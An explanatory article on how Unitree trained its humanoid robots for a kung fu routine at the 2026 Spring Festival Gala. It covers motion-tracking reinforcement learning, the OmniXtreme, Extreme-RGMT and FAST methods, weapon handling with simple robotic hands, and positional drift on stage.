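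If the new robot's centre of mass rose by two metres in the jump, it would have roughly three times the G1's jumping power for its weight. It would have taken off at 6.3 m/s, and reaching that speed over a half-metre push takes an average of about 150 watts per kilogram of robot. A G1 that reached 3.5 m/s, its peak in the published wall-flip experiment, over a 30-centimetre push would need about 50 watts per kilogram. The difference is smaller if the two metres instead refers to how high the new robot lifted its feet with its knees tucked.

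Zhou Di, a senior engineer at China's Ministry of Science and Technology, credited the robot's speed to Unitree's own motors, which produce high torque for their weight, and to a lighter body that uses less energy. An unnamed industry insider told Yicai that the battery also had to be kept from overheating. Neither gave a motor specification. Xinhua reports that at that month's robot games in Beijing, city official Jiang Guangzhi also attributed higher jumps and heavier lifts to better joint motors and reducers.

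Longer legs also helped, because they give the motors more distance over which to accelerate the body. The jump is therefore not a measure of motor progress alone, and Unitree has not said whether the robot's motors were developed from those it built for the gala.

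## How does a robot learn dozens of kung fu moves?

Engineers mostly teach humanoid robots acrobatics through motion tracking, in which the robot follows a reference motion while keeping its balance and correcting for disturbances. Unitree has only outlined how it trained Wu BOT, but published experiments on the G1 show how the usual steps work. The experiments closest to Unitree are in *OmniXtreme*, which Wang Xingxing co-wrote.

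### Fitting a human backflip to a robot

One recording that Wang and colleagues used for OmniXtreme, from Carnegie Mellon University, shows a person crawling forward and then doing a backflip. At 50 frames a second, a common rate in this work, a one-second backflip fills 50 frames. Each frame gives the position of the trunk and the angle of every joint.

A program then fits the recording to the robot, a step called retargeting. For each frame, it looks for the joint angles that bring the robot closest to the performer's pose without bending any joint past its limit. The G1s in these experiments had 29 degrees of freedom, far fewer than a human body, so the fitted motion loses some details, such as the curve of the spine.

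The difference in size also affects the timing of jumps. Suppose the performer is 1.76 metres tall, a third taller than the G1, and the program shrinks every distance by a quarter but keeps the timing. The robot would then have to rise and fall as if gravity were a quarter weaker, which it can't do. Cutting the time in the air by about 13% makes the arc possible, but the robot then has to spin faster to finish a flip.

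In a retargeted motion, the feet may also slide along the floor or sink into it. Engineers can smooth a recording and correct its contacts with the floor. Even then, the reference motion is a target that the robot may be unable to copy exactly.

### Practising for points

The policy practises the fitted backflip in simulation, where the training program scores each step by how closely the robot matches the reference motion. A simple version of the reward is

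score = exp(−d² ÷ 0.3²)

where d is the distance in metres between where the robot's body parts are and where they should be. A perfect match scores 1. An error of 10 centimetres scores 0.89, 30 centimetres scores 0.37 and 60 centimetres scores only 0.02.

Wang and colleagues add up six scores of this kind. Two half-weight scores compare the trunk's position and orientation with the reference. Four full-weight scores do the same for the positions, orientations, speeds and rotation speeds of the body parts, so a perfect step earns five points. The program subtracts points for sudden changes in the commands, for joints that go past their limits and for unwanted contacts.

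A robot could collect many of these points by standing still, because a person is also upright before and after a backflip. The program therefore ends an attempt as soon as the trunk, a hand or a foot is more than 25 centimetres higher or lower than in the reference motion, so a robot that stays on the floor during the flip stops earning points.

Landing is also hard to learn, because a robot that cannot yet take off properly never gets to practise it. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (Amadio and Mingo Hoffman, 2026) describes a common solution. The training program starts each attempt at a random point in a recording, more often in the parts that the robot tracks badly. A simulated robot can thus begin upside down in mid-air, with the right speed and spin, and practise landing before it has learned to jump.

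The usual learning algorithm is proximal policy optimization, which limits how much the policy can change in one update. It rates commands by whether the score was higher than the estimate from a second neural network, the critic. The critic runs only during training, so it can use information that a real robot lacks, such as its exact position and speed.

Amadio and Mingo Hoffman ran 8,192 simulated robots at once and updated the policy 20,000 times, which took about 25 hours on one consumer graphics card. If each robot took 24 steps between updates, as in OmniXtreme, the total was about 3.9 billion steps, or two and a half years of practice at 50 steps a second.

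### From joint angles to torque

The policy does not usually set the torque of each motor directly. It gives every joint a target angle, and a much simpler controller turns the target into torque:

torque = kp × (target angle − actual angle) − kd × joint speed

The first part acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target. The second acts like a damper that resists movement, which keeps the joint from overshooting and shaking. The constants kp and kd set the strength of the spring and the damper.

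For the G1's knee, the formulas and motor data in *OmniXtreme* give a kp of about 99 N·m per radian and a kd of about 6.3 N·m for each radian per second. If the knee is half a radian (29 degrees) short of its target and moving towards it at 2 radians per second, the spring contributes about 50 N·m and the damper subtracts about 13, so the motor produces about 37.

During a fast take-off, the policy can use the target angle just to set the torque, even if the knee will never reach that angle. If the knee is extending at 12 radians per second, the damper alone takes away 76 N·m. To get 100 N·m of push, the policy has to place the target about 100 degrees beyond the knee's current angle, which may be well past a straight leg.

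In *Extreme-RGMT*, the robot's policy issued new targets 50 times a second, while the simple controller recalculated the torque 500 times a second. So if a foot hits the floor early, the motors start to respond before the policy's next command arrives.

### Preparing for a real floor

No simulation matches a real robot exactly. A policy trained on only one simulated floor may depend on that floor's grip and fail on a slightly more slippery one. Engineers therefore vary the simulation from one attempt to the next, a technique called domain randomization.

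In the first stage of OmniXtreme's training, the program varied the coefficient of static friction from 0.3 to 1.6 and shifted the robot's centre of mass by up to five centimetres in some directions. It also delayed commands by up to 15 milliseconds, during which a robot spinning at 15 radians per second turns 13 degrees. Every one to three seconds, it gave the robot a push that changed its horizontal speed by up to 0.5 m/s in each direction.

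The policy has to work in every version of the world it encounters, and if those versions vary too much, the safest response is often a cautious movement that no longer looks like the reference. For this reason, Wang and colleagues kept the variation moderate in the first stage and increased it later.

After training, engineers copy the policy to the robot's own computer. The same network that controlled the simulated robot now receives readings from real sensors and sends its targets to real motors. Moving a policy from simulation to a real robot is called simulation-to-real transfer. In the published experiments on the G1, the policy usually stops learning once it is on the robot.

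### What Unitree says it did

Unitree started with about a hundred martial arts moves and cut them to a few dozen for the show. Its best-known training figure, hundreds of millions of simulated runs for the launched flips, is ambiguous because CGTN (2026) calls the runs "tests" and Geopolitechs calls them "training iterations". Neither source specifies whether the later adjustments on physical robots involved more training for the policy or changes to things like the launcher and the timing.

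The figure is less remarkable than it sounds. Taking 300 million as an example, and Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's single graphics card as the yardstick, the work involved depends on what Unitree counted:

| What Unitree may have counted | Time on one graphics card |
|---|---|
| Single control steps | about 2 hours |
| Complete attempts of 3 seconds each | about 12 days |
| Updates to the policy | more than 40 years |

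Either of the first two would be ordinary for this kind of training. Researchers normally use "iteration" in the third sense, but that meaning is implausible here.

Unitree's main claim about its method is that it used pre-training. Engineers first train a policy on a wide range of movements, then fine-tune it by training it further on the movements needed for one job. Unitree wrote in its release that it "fine-tuned pre-trained general control models" so that the robots could adjust their positions while performing martial arts.

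Live Science's *Humanoid robots show off creepily impressive kung-fu moves during Lunar New Year* describes two models. Unitree trained one on data from many stunts, which made later fine-tuning more effective. The other handled fast movement and brought the robots to their target positions with a human-like gait. A Unitree technician told Huanqiu that the company included the weapons in its simulations. Unitree has not said how large the models were, how many movements they were trained on or whether a single policy controlled all the stunts on stage.

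### Stopping and switching in mid-sequence

According to Wang Xingxing, the pre-trained model could stop stably partway through a sequence and switch to a different move. Unitree's older policies, each trained for one move, could not do this.

The published methods suggest why. A policy trained only on a backflip has practised only the situations that occur in one. It has never learned to stand up from the take-off crouch, so if the act suddenly requires the robot to stay on the ground at that point, the policy's commands may well make it fall. Training on thousands of movements gives a policy practice in slowing down, stepping and standing up from many postures.

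With such a policy, the software changes the robot's behaviour mostly by changing the reference motion. It can replace the rest of a kick with a standing pose or the beginning of another move. The policy in *Extreme-RGMT* receives the reference motion only a fifth of a second ahead, so the software can still change everything after that.

Physics still limits when a robot can stop. Once it has left the floor for a flip, it has to finish. A robot running at 4 m/s cannot go straight into a still pose, so the new reference motion has to include a few steps to slow down. Wang's claim therefore makes most sense when the robot has a foot on the floor and is not moving too fast.

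The older approach used a separate policy for each move. The simplest way to join these policies is to start and end every move in the same neutral stance, which can make a routine look like a series of separate tricks. With a general policy, one move can flow into the next. It also saves time if the director changes the order of the moves in rehearsal. Unitree has not published tests of how often its robots went straight from one move to another without falling.

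### Why one policy loses accuracy

Training one general policy on every movement from the start is convenient, but that policy often performs each movement less accurately than a policy trained on that movement alone. The difference in accuracy is largest for hard moves.

All the movements share the same network. When a backflip goes badly, the training algorithm may adjust the network to command a harder push from a crouch. The next adjustment may come from a low sweeping kick, for which the robot should stay down. If the network cannot distinguish the two situations, each adjustment partly undoes the other, and the robot may end up with a medium push that is too weak for the flip and too strong for the kick. Researchers call this gradient interference because the algorithm uses gradients to determine how to adjust the network.

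The reference motion shows which move is coming, so a policy network with enough capacity could learn to respond differently to each move. But according to Wang and colleagues, most earlier trackers used fairly simple networks, which perform less well as the movements become more varied.

There is also little training data for hard moves. *Extreme-RGMT* used 3.1 hours of recordings, of which only 17 minutes were hard for its first policy. Success at these moves often depends on a fraction of a second around take-off or landing. The program also cuts failed attempts short, so the policy gets less practice on hard moves than on easy ones, even though it needs more.

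### How OmniXtreme combines many experts

OmniXtreme avoids much of this interference by training experts first. Each expert is a small policy that learns one reference motion by the method described above. The experts don't share a network, so training one on a backflip cannot make another worse at a kick. Engineers can also train them at the same time on different computers.

The next step is distillation, in which a single larger policy learns to copy all the experts. Training it only on recordings of the experts would not be enough, because a good expert rarely makes large mistakes, so its recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one. The shared policy's small errors would lead it into situations it hadn't been trained on, where it would make larger errors.

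OmniXtreme handles this with a technique called dataset aggregation, or DAgger. The shared policy controls the simulated robot, even when it makes mistakes. At every step, the program computes what the right expert would have done in that situation and stores the answer as a training example. The shared policy thus learns to correct the mistakes it actually makes.

It learns to produce commands by flow matching, a method related to those behind AI image generators. During training, the program takes an expert's command A and mixes it with random noise N:

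mixture = (1 − t) × A + t × N

The number t lies between 0 and 1 and sets the share of noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and an observation o, which contains the robot's recent movements and the reference motion. Its output v should equal the difference between the noise and the expert's command. The training algorithm reduces the average squared error:

loss = average of ‖v(mixture, t, o) − (N − A)‖²

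On the robot, the policy starts with pure noise and removes it in five steps. Suppose the expert's command for one joint is 0.8 and the random starting value is −0.4. The policy's ideal output is the starting value minus the command, or −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Each step subtracts a fifth of that, so the value moves from −0.4 to −0.16, 0.08, 0.32, 0.56 and finally 0.8. The policy does this for all 29 joints at once.

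When its inputs don't distinguish between several answers, an ordinary network trained to minimize squared error tends to blend them. Flow matching can keep them separate, because different starting noise can lead to different commands. The shared policy is also much bigger than the experts. Judging from the layer sizes in the paper, each expert has about 250,000 adjustable numbers, while the final layers of the shared policy alone have more than 14 million. Even so, the G1's onboard computer calculates a full set of commands in about 10 milliseconds, half the time available.

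### The corrective second stage

The shared policy tracks movements well in simulation but is not yet reliable on a real robot. In the second stage, the researchers freeze it, so that it no longer changes, and train a small extra network by reinforcement learning. This network produces a correction, which the robot adds to the original command:

final command = shared policy's command + correction

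The researchers made the simulation harder by adding realistic motor limits, making several of the random disturbances 50% larger, and adding bouncy contacts and small steps in the floor. Under the motor limits, the knee's torque begins to fall at 14.5 radians per second and reaches zero at 22.7. They also let each attempt continue until the robot was 37.5 centimetres from the right height, instead of 25, so the correcting network could learn to recover from bigger errors.

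The third change was a penalty for hard braking with the knees. The policy loses points whenever a knee brakes with more than 150 watts, and the penalty grows with the square of the excess. By the earlier estimate, landing an ordinary flip takes about 0.8 kilowatts of braking, or 400 watts per knee. The penalty at that level is five points per step, which cancels the reward for perfect tracking. Training therefore strongly favors softer landings, even if they match the reference less closely.

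To see which changes mattered, the researchers added them one at a time and tried the results on a real G1:

| Training | Flips | Breakdance | Acrobatics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared policy only | unstable | unstable | always failed |
| With motor limits | stable | unstable | unstable |
| With larger disturbances as well | stable | stable | stopped by power protection |
| With the braking penalty as well | stable | stable | stable |

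Only the acrobatic moves needed all three changes. The paper reports these results only as ratings, without the number of attempts behind each, so they show which changes helped but not by how much.

### How well OmniXtreme worked

In simulation, Wang and colleagues compared OmniXtreme with two other ways of training a general policy. All the methods used the same motions and networks of similar capacity. An attempt counted as a success if the robot stayed close enough to the reference motion until the end.

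| Method | All training motions | Hard training motions | New motions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy trained on everything from scratch | 83% | 79% | 85% |
| Experts copied into an ordinary network | 95% | 89% | 86% |
| OmniXtreme, first stage only | 97% | 95% | 89% |
| OmniXtreme, both stages | 99% | 96% | 90% |

Most of the improvement on hard motions came from training experts first. Copying them into an ordinary network raised success from 79% to 89%, and flow matching added another six points. The second stage added less than one point in simulation, but on the real robot it stabilized acrobatics that had consistently failed. A good simulation score therefore doesn't reliably show that a policy is ready for a physical robot.

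OmniXtreme failed more often on the new motions (last column) than on the flips and handsprings it had practised, even though the new motions were mostly walking, turning and simple dancing. It works best when engineers know the moves in advance.

The full system succeeded in 143 of the 157 real-robot trials described earlier, or 91%. Its 93% success rate in martial arts comes from only 30 attempts at three kicks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 98%. The paper reports no real-robot results for the two rival methods.

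The categories are also broader than their names. According to the paper's appendix, the seven "flips" include a forward roll and a backward roll. The appendix also lists a military crawl among the handsprings, though this may be a numbering mistake. The rolls probably have little effect on the flip category's 96% success rate. If the researchers tried every move equally often and both failures occurred in the other five moves, the success rate for those five would still be about 95%.

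Most of the failures happened during hard landings, when the motors drew too much current, exceeded their power limits or pulled the battery's voltage too low, which triggered the robot's protective systems. The researchers report that the same motions worked reliably in simulation and that neither poor tracking nor loss of balance caused the failures. Better training in the same simulation would therefore not be enough to prevent them. The researchers call for more accurate models of the motors and the battery.

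### Did OmniXtreme run on stage?

There is no evidence that OmniXtreme was used for the gala routine. Unitree's release does not mention it, and the OmniXtreme paper does not list the gala among its experiments. The Beijing Municipal Government dates the system's public launch to 6 March, 18 days after the show.

However, there are good reasons to suspect a connection. Two of the paper's ten authors, including Wang Xingxing, worked at Unitree, and several others belonged to a laboratory that Unitree runs jointly with the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Both teams trained a general policy first and refined it afterwards. Their work also overlapped, since the paper appeared in February 2026 and Unitree had been preparing for the gala since November. OmniXtreme's library includes several moves that resemble parts of Wu BOT, such as a kip-up, a Thomas flare, butterfly kicks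 and two spinning sword slashes.

The library does not include a flip from a launcher, a vault over a table or a backflip off a wall. The published policy also receives no information about obstacles. Unitree would have had to add a lot to use it for the whole routine. The company may have used a system related to OmniXtreme, an independent system based on similar ideas or a mix of general and specialized policies.

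### Other ways to train a general policy

Other research groups reached the same goal by different routes. *Extreme-RGMT* reversed OmniXtreme's order and trained a general policy before turning to the hard moves. The first version completed more than 99% of the ordinary motions from its training sources but only 21% of the hard motions in OmniXtreme's public collection.

Simply continuing the training on hard motions raised that figure to 71%, but the policy became worse at ordinary movement. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it is a risk whenever engineers fine-tune a pre-trained model. To prevent it, the team had 80% of the simulated robots practise hard motions while the rest repeated motions that the policy had already mastered. For the second group, the training algorithm penalized any difference between the new policy's commands and the old ones:

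penalty = average of ‖new command − old command‖²

The final policy completed all the hard motions in OmniXtreme's collection and remained as good at ordinary ones. On a real G1, it succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts at difficult recorded moves. OmniXtreme's success rate was about the same, though the two teams tested different moves.

The team also tested OmniXtreme's public model in simulation. It completed 100% of the motions in its own collection, with slightly smaller errors than Extreme-RGMT. The team then tested both systems on the same kinds of moves, using rougher reference motions that had been cleaned less after retargeting. OmniXtreme's success rate fell to 36%, while Extreme-RGMT reached 91%.

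That result comes from a competitor, whose own policy was trained partly on the archive that supplied the rougher motions. The test also probably contained only 11 motions, since most of the success rates on it are exact elevenths. Still, the drop is large, and it fits OmniXtreme's weaker results on new motions. This weakness would matter little for a gala act, because engineers have months to clean and practise each reference motion, but it would matter much more if the robot had to copy a person's movements live.

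*General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes FAST, a system that resembles Unitree's brief description even more closely. FAST comes from a separate team and appeared four days before the gala. Its general policy contains several smaller networks and mixes their commands according to the situation, so each can specialize in different kinds of movement. To add new motions, the researchers freeze this policy and train a small correcting network, as in OmniXtreme's second stage. A penalty keeps the combined commands close to the frozen policy's, which limits how much the robot forgets its old motions even though it no longer practises them.

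Unlike OmniXtreme, FAST reduces the reward for copying a reference motion accurately when that motion looks badly balanced, and it uses a separate reward to encourage the robot to stay stable. This suits a robot that follows unpredictable instructions, but in a kung fu act, where an off-balance pose may be the whole point, too much caution would spoil the move.

Much of this method seems unnecessary for everyday movement. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman trained one policy on 11,151 motions in a single stage, without experts or flow matching. In simulation, the policy and every variation they tried completed all 1,024 test motions without falling. Their test was easier than OmniXtreme's, since it counted only falls as failures and consisted of motions such as walking, dancing, gestures and stretching. The policy benefited most from a short memory of the last ten steps of movement and reference data.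 Without it, errors in the trunk's position and orientation grew by 38% to 50%.

The difficulty of training a general policy therefore depends heavily on which moves it has to learn. A fairly simple tracker may have been able to handle some of the slower forms in Wu BOT. The flips, spins and hard landings justify the more elaborate methods.

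## How did the robots handle staffs, nunchucks and swords?

In the weapon scenes, the robots had to control a moving object as well as their own bodies. Geopolitechs reports that the G1s sparred with the students, caught staffs and spun them. They also swung nunchucks, two short handles joined by a chain or cord. CGTN mentions the nunchucks alongside front flips, as well as weapon-seizing scenes, in which a robot kept its grip while a person applied force to the weapon. The H2 closed the act with a slower sword routine. Xiong calls its weapon a broadsword, but the Unitree technician who spoke to Huanqiu used the word *jian*, a straight, double-edged sword.

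Xiong's article is an annotated translation of an analysis of the footage by Ye Shuo, a user of the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. Ye Shuo concluded that the robots gripped all these weapons rather than having them fixed to their hands.

### Which scenes needed a hand that opens?

A robot has to open and close its hand to catch a staff or change weapons during the act. Striking, blocking and swinging a nunchuck by one handle need only a firm grip, which a simple clamp could provide. A firm grip is also enough to twirl a staff with the wrists and shoulders, but a wrist soon reaches the end of its range. To keep the staff turning in one direction, the robot has to open its hand, either to let the staff rotate inside it or to pass the staff to the other hand. Geopolitechs doesn't specify which kind of spin the G1s did.

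Ye Shuo saw only clenched fists on the G1s throughout the routine. That is hard to reconcile with catching a staff, though a hand that opens for half a second is easy to miss in a wide shot. A training video that Unitree released later shows the fingers gripping, according to an update to Xiong's article. The G1s therefore probably had working hands, but the broadcast is weak evidence of how much they used them.

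The H2 held the sword in its right hand and kept its left hand flat. Ye Shuo thought the left hand looked like a replacement part with no moving joints. Such a hand would have been enough for the closing fist-and-palm salute, in which the left palm traditionally covers the right fist. However, Live Science reports that both models had new dexterous hands.

### Ten joints, two drives

In its press release, Unitree Robotics says only that the new hands supported "rapid switching and stable gripping" of martial arts props. The company has since given more detail on a product page for the Dex2/5, which it advertises as a "Gala-style" hand. The Dex2/5 is probably the hand the G1s used on stage, or a closely related model, although the version on sale may differ.

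The Dex2/5 has five fingers with two joints each, giving it ten degrees of freedom, but only two drives. One moves the thumb, and the other curls the remaining four fingers together by pulling on tendons. Xiong's article describes the stage hands as having many degrees of freedom, which fits the number of joints but not the number of movements the robot can control separately. If the gala G1s had the 29 body joints used in the OmniXtreme experiments, two of these hands would bring them to 33 driven degrees of freedom, ten fewer than the 43 that Unitree offers on its educational model.

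The simple design saves weight. A Dex2/5 weighs 365 grams. The older Unitree Dex3-1, which has three fingers, seven degrees of freedom and 33 touch sensors, weighs 710 grams. The Unitree Dex5-1, with 16 driven degrees of freedom, weighs 1.1 kilograms. Weight at the end of an arm is a particular problem in acrobatics. The G1's wall flip in *OmniRetarget* peaks at 15 radians per second. At that rate, a hand 40 centimetres from the axis of rotation pulls outwards on the arm with about 33 newtons if it is a Dex2/5 and 99 newtons if it is a Dex5-1.

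The hands also have to withstand contact with the floor. Ye Shuo saw the robots balance on the tip of one foot and a supporting hand during the sweep kick. Unitree reports that the Dex2/5 passed more than 100 drop tests and 100,000 fatigue cycles, but doesn't give the drop height or the load.

The hand is only moderately strong and fast. The thumb presses with 15 newtons of force, as do the other four fingers combined. Unitree rates the hand to hold a hard, round object weighing up to 1.5 kilograms. Making a fist takes at least half a second, during which a staff thrown at 3 m/s travels 1.5 metres. Closing around a staff is quicker, but the fingers still have to start moving before it arrives.

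Unitree lists the Dex2/5 as compatible with the G1 and R1 robots, but not with the H2. The hand that held the sword was therefore probably a different model, and Unitree has not published its specifications.

### How a weapon pulls on the robot

A weapon shifts the robot's balance even when it is held still. If a 35-kilogram robot holds a half-kilogram staff with the staff's middle one metre in front of its body, the combined centre of mass moves forward by about 1.4 centimetres. OmniXtreme's training covered larger shifts, so a policy trained this way could probably stand and walk with a staff without practising with one.

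A nunchuck is less predictable because its free handle swings like a pendulum whose pivot is also moving. To keep the handle on a circular path, the robot has to pull it inwards with a force of

force = mass × (rotation speed)² × distance from the pivot

Suppose the free handle weighs 0.15 kilograms, its centre of mass is 0.3 metres from the pivot, and it makes three turns a second, or 18.8 radians per second. These are assumed values, since Unitree has not published the size, weight or speed of the stage nunchucks. The pull is then

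0.15 × 18.8² × 0.3 ≈ 16 newtons

This is slightly more than the Dex2/5's rated load. The comparison is rough, because fingers hold a handle differently from a ball, and a textured or shaped handle would be easier to grip. The pull drops to 7 newtons at two turns a second and rises to 28 at four, so the choreographers could keep the load within the hand's limits by having the robots swing more slowly.

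The pull hardly threatens the robot's balance, because it changes direction so quickly that it moves a 35-kilogram robot's centre of mass by only about 1.3 millimetres either way. It affects the arm much more. If the hand is 25 centimetres from the elbow, the elbow has to resist up to 4 N·m of torque in one direction, then the same in the other a sixth of a second later.

Starting, stopping and reversing the swing are probably harder than keeping it going. In a vertical circle, the chain stays taut at the top only above a certain speed, a little over 0.9 turns a second in this example. Below that speed the chain goes slack, and the handle falls freely until the chain jerks tight again. Where the handle goes next depends on small differences in the hand's position and timing, and it may hit the robot's arm. A policy that issues 50 sets of commands a second also has little time to react, because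 at three turns a second the handle moves 22 degrees between commands.

### Training with the weapon in hand

The Unitree technician told Huanqiu that the main difficulty with the staffs, nunchucks and sword was sensing the weapon's state and any outside disturbance in real time and adapting to both. To address this, Unitree built physical models of the weapons and included them in large-scale reinforcement learning in simulation. The technician said this taught the robots to sense how the weapon moved in their hands and to control the torque they applied to it.

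To simulate a staff, engineers need its length, weight and weight distribution. For a nunchuck, they also have to model the second handle and the chain, including what happens when the chain goes slack or the handle strikes the robot. The simulated robot then practises its movements with this extra load. Engineers would normally vary the weapon's weight and grip position between attempts, as they do the floor's friction, but Unitree has not disclosed whether it did.

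The robot may not need a sensor on the weapon, because its policy can compare the target angle it set for each joint with the angle the joint reached. If the simple controller in the elbow acts like a spring with a stiffness of 40 N·m per radian, an assumed but plausible value, the nunchuck's pull of 4 N·m holds the joint about 6 degrees from its target. That error rises and falls with each turn of the handle. At three turns a second, ten steps cover more than half a turn, so a policy that takes the last ten steps as input, like the one Amadio and Mingo Hoffman found most effective, could estimate where the handle is.

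The Dex2/5 hand reports the position, speed and torque of its joints. These readings could let a robot sense a weapon, but Unitree has not confirmed that it works this way. Unitree's specifications do not mention touch sensors. Without them, a hand can detect that something is resisting its fingers, but not where on the fingers the object is pressing or whether it has begun to slip.

### Yielding without letting go

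A staff fight also exposes the robots to sudden blows. CGTN says they keep their grip under outside force through compliant control, which lets a robot give way a little when pushed and then return to its planned movement.

A blow that passed on a momentum of 1.5 kg·m/s, as if 0.3 kilograms of the student's staff stopped dead from 5 m/s, would change the speed of a 35-kilogram robot by only 0.04 m/s, far less than the strongest random pushes in OmniXtreme's training. Such a blow is unlikely to knock the robot over, and the greater risk is that the robot loses its grip on its staff. If stiff arms stop a half-kilogram staff within a hundredth of a second, the hands carry an average of 150 newtons. If the arms give way and take five times as long, the average falls to 30 newtons, and the staff moves back by less than eight centimetres.

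The arms have to be soft while the fingers grip tightly. In the spring-and-damper controller described earlier, engineers can make a joint softer by lowering its spring constant. An outside torque of 10 N·m turns a joint by about 14 degrees if the constant is 40 N·m per radian, and by about 57 degrees if it is 10. The Dex2/5 hand accepts stiffness and damping settings for its own joints, so Unitree could have combined a firm hand with a soft arm. But an arm that is too soft would lag in a fast strike.

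A policy can also learn to yield by moving the target angle in the direction of a push. The usual motion-tracking reward discourages yielding, so engineers have to simulate pushes and reward the robot for yielding to them. *Into My Arms* (2026), a study of robots that carry objects and people, cites SoftMimic, which learns compliance for the whole body, and GentleHumanoid, which learns it for the upper body. Unitree has not named the method it used.

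Seizing a weapon strains both balance and grip for longer. If a student pulls a staff forwards with 50 newtons at a height of 80 centimetres, the pull tips the robot about its toes with a torque of 40 N·m. A 35-kilogram robot whose centre of mass is ten centimetres behind its toes can resist only 34 N·m, so it has to lean back or step forward. Two Dex2/5 hands are also rated for only about 30 newtons. Their real limit may be higher, because gears can often hold more than their motors can pull, and in a rehearsed scene the student can pull gently.

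Ye Shuo noticed that when two children dived over the robots' staffs, the robot in front lowered its staff further and faster than the one behind, and the child in front was also lower. Ye Shuo inferred that the front robot had noticed the poor jump and moved its staff out of the way. Compliant control cannot explain that, because nothing had touched the staff yet. The robot would have needed to see the child and predict the dive, and Unitree has never described a system that does this. Two slightly different reference motions, or an ordinary difference in how closely the robots followed the same one, would also produce the difference without such a system.

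### Catching a staff and flipping a nunchuck

Research published later in 2026 shows how hard catching is when a robot has to respond to whatever a person throws. In *Reflex*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 to catch cardboard boxes using a camera on its torso. The robot caught 65% of throws from 2.5 metres and 40% from 5 metres, compared with 85% and 68% for three human catchers. It trapped each box between its forearms and chest, so it didn't have to close its fingers at the right moment.

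The boxes took about a second to arrive. The robot's commands lagged behind its camera by a median of 69 milliseconds, during which an object moving at 3 m/s travels about 20 centimetres. The robot therefore had to predict each box's path from a series of images. In simulation, its success rate fell by 36 to 40 percentage points when the researchers gave it only the latest image.

In *Workhorse* (2026), a G1 used both hands to catch a box that had been in the air for about 0.56 seconds, then set it down. An external laptop planned the robot's movements. The paper gives success rates only for simulation, so it doesn't show how often the real robot makes the catch.

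Catching a staff would be harder in one way, because the fingers have to close around a narrow object. But a student could have thrown the staff to the same place on the same beat in every rehearsal, or placed it in the robot's hand. The robot could then close its fingers on schedule without tracking the staff. Unitree has not explained whether the robots used sensors to locate the staffs, but a live act could hardly have relied on a catch that worked only two times in three.

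Robots had also handled nunchucks before. *Robot Composite Learning and the Nunchaku Flipping Challenge* (2017) used a robot arm with a humanlike hand to learn to swing up the free handle, let the chain roll over the hand and grasp the nunchuck again. The researchers recorded a person doing this flip and divided it into stages. After each trial, the robot graded its own performance, and the system adjusted when to move from one stage to the next. The nunchuck had no sensor. A companion simulation study, *Multiform Adaptive Robot Skill Learning from Humans* (2017), calls this kind of flip an extreme challenge because it depends on precise timing and control of contact.

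If the G1s kept their fists closed, as Ye Shuo observed, they did not do this trick on stage. Unlike an arm bolted to a base, they had to move their whole bodies and keep their balance while swinging a nunchuck.

### Holding an object and turning it in the fingers

Another robot at the gala, made by the Beijing company Galbot, had more skilful hands. In a short film, it rolled walnuts in its left hand, a traditional Chinese pastime, while passing someone water with its right. Wang He, Galbot's founder and chief technology officer, told Huanqiu that many five-fingered hands still work like "a big clamp" that can only hold an object and hand it over. Wang defines real dexterity as using several fingers together to twist, turn or roll something.

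A staff held in a closed fist moves with the forearm, so a robot can aim it by moving its arm and body. Moving a walnut around in the palm requires neighbouring fingers to push in different directions at the same time, while the points where they touch it keep changing. The Dex2/5 could hardly do this, because its four fingers share one drive and always curl together.

Galbot also trained its robot by reinforcement learning in simulation, vice-president Luan Qing told Huanqiu. The walnuts are irregular, and the friction between them and the fingers changes as they turn, so the company did not program a fixed path for each finger. It then added a model that rapidly makes small adjustments to the fingers' force and angle in response to what happens on the real robot. Galbot gave no success rate. The walnuts appear in only one or two shots of a film, which, unlike a live act, can use the best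 of several takes.

The gala's directors had also hoped to show a robot spinning a pen, but the trick did not make it into the show. Wang He claims that Galbot was the first to spin a pen with a real robotic hand, about three years after Nvidia researchers did it in simulation. The long, thin pen has to keep its momentum as it passes from finger to finger, so spinning it is a small-scale version of the staff twirls that a clamped fist cannot do.

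Unitree has worked on this kind of skill separately from Wu BOT. The Hangzhou government's *Unitree Robotics appointed 2026 Spring Festival Gala partner* (2026) reports that Unitree's Dex5 hand can handle cards and solve a Rubik's Cube. But according to ITES's *Dexterous Hands* (2026), Unitree named the dexterity and durability of hands as one of two main barriers to the mass use of humanoids when it replied to questions about its share sale. In the same replies, the company listed touch sensing, precise control, durability and cost as the weak points.

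## How did the robots keep their places and stay in time?

Kicks, flips and running turns all leave a robot slightly out of place, and these errors add up over a long routine. Wang Xingxing told Cheng's interviewer that intense moves could make each robot drift a little, so Unitree developed positioning technology to bring the robots back to fixed places. Running between formations made this harder, because a robot on the right path can still hit another if its timing is off.

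### How small errors add up

Suppose a robot comes out of a spin facing two degrees off, then runs five metres in a straight line towards its mark. Its sideways error is

5 m × sin 2° ≈ 0.17 m

or about 17 centimetres. Unless something corrects the heading, the next run adds to the error.

Landings and stumbles also move a robot off its mark. If thirty moves each shift it three centimetres in random directions, the shifts partly cancel, and the robot typically ends up about 16 centimetres away (3 × √30). If every shift is in the same direction, it ends up 90 centimetres away.

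Real robots can drift in this more harmful way. Shehata (2026), in *From Festival Video to the Stage*, trained a G1 to perform Awa Odori, a Japanese festival dance, for 9.7 minutes without a break. The choreography required the robot to stay on one spot, but it finished about 1.5 metres behind its starting point. It occasionally lost its balance, and each recovery left it a few centimetres further back. The dance had no flips or fast runs, so a robot performing a kung fu routine would probably drift faster.

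Missed steps were only part of the cause. The policy tried to hold the robot's position using an estimate of it, and Shehata explains that when the estimate slowly drifted, the robot drifted with it. Keeping a formation therefore requires an accurate estimate of where the robot is and a policy that can act on that estimate without spoiling the kung fu.

### Estimating position from the body

The fastest estimates come from proprioception, which uses an accelerometer, joint sensors and a gyroscope that measures how quickly the robot is turning. While a foot stands still on the floor, the leg's joint angles give the trunk's position relative to that foot. The software adds up the movement from each step to estimate how far the robot has travelled, a method called leg odometry.

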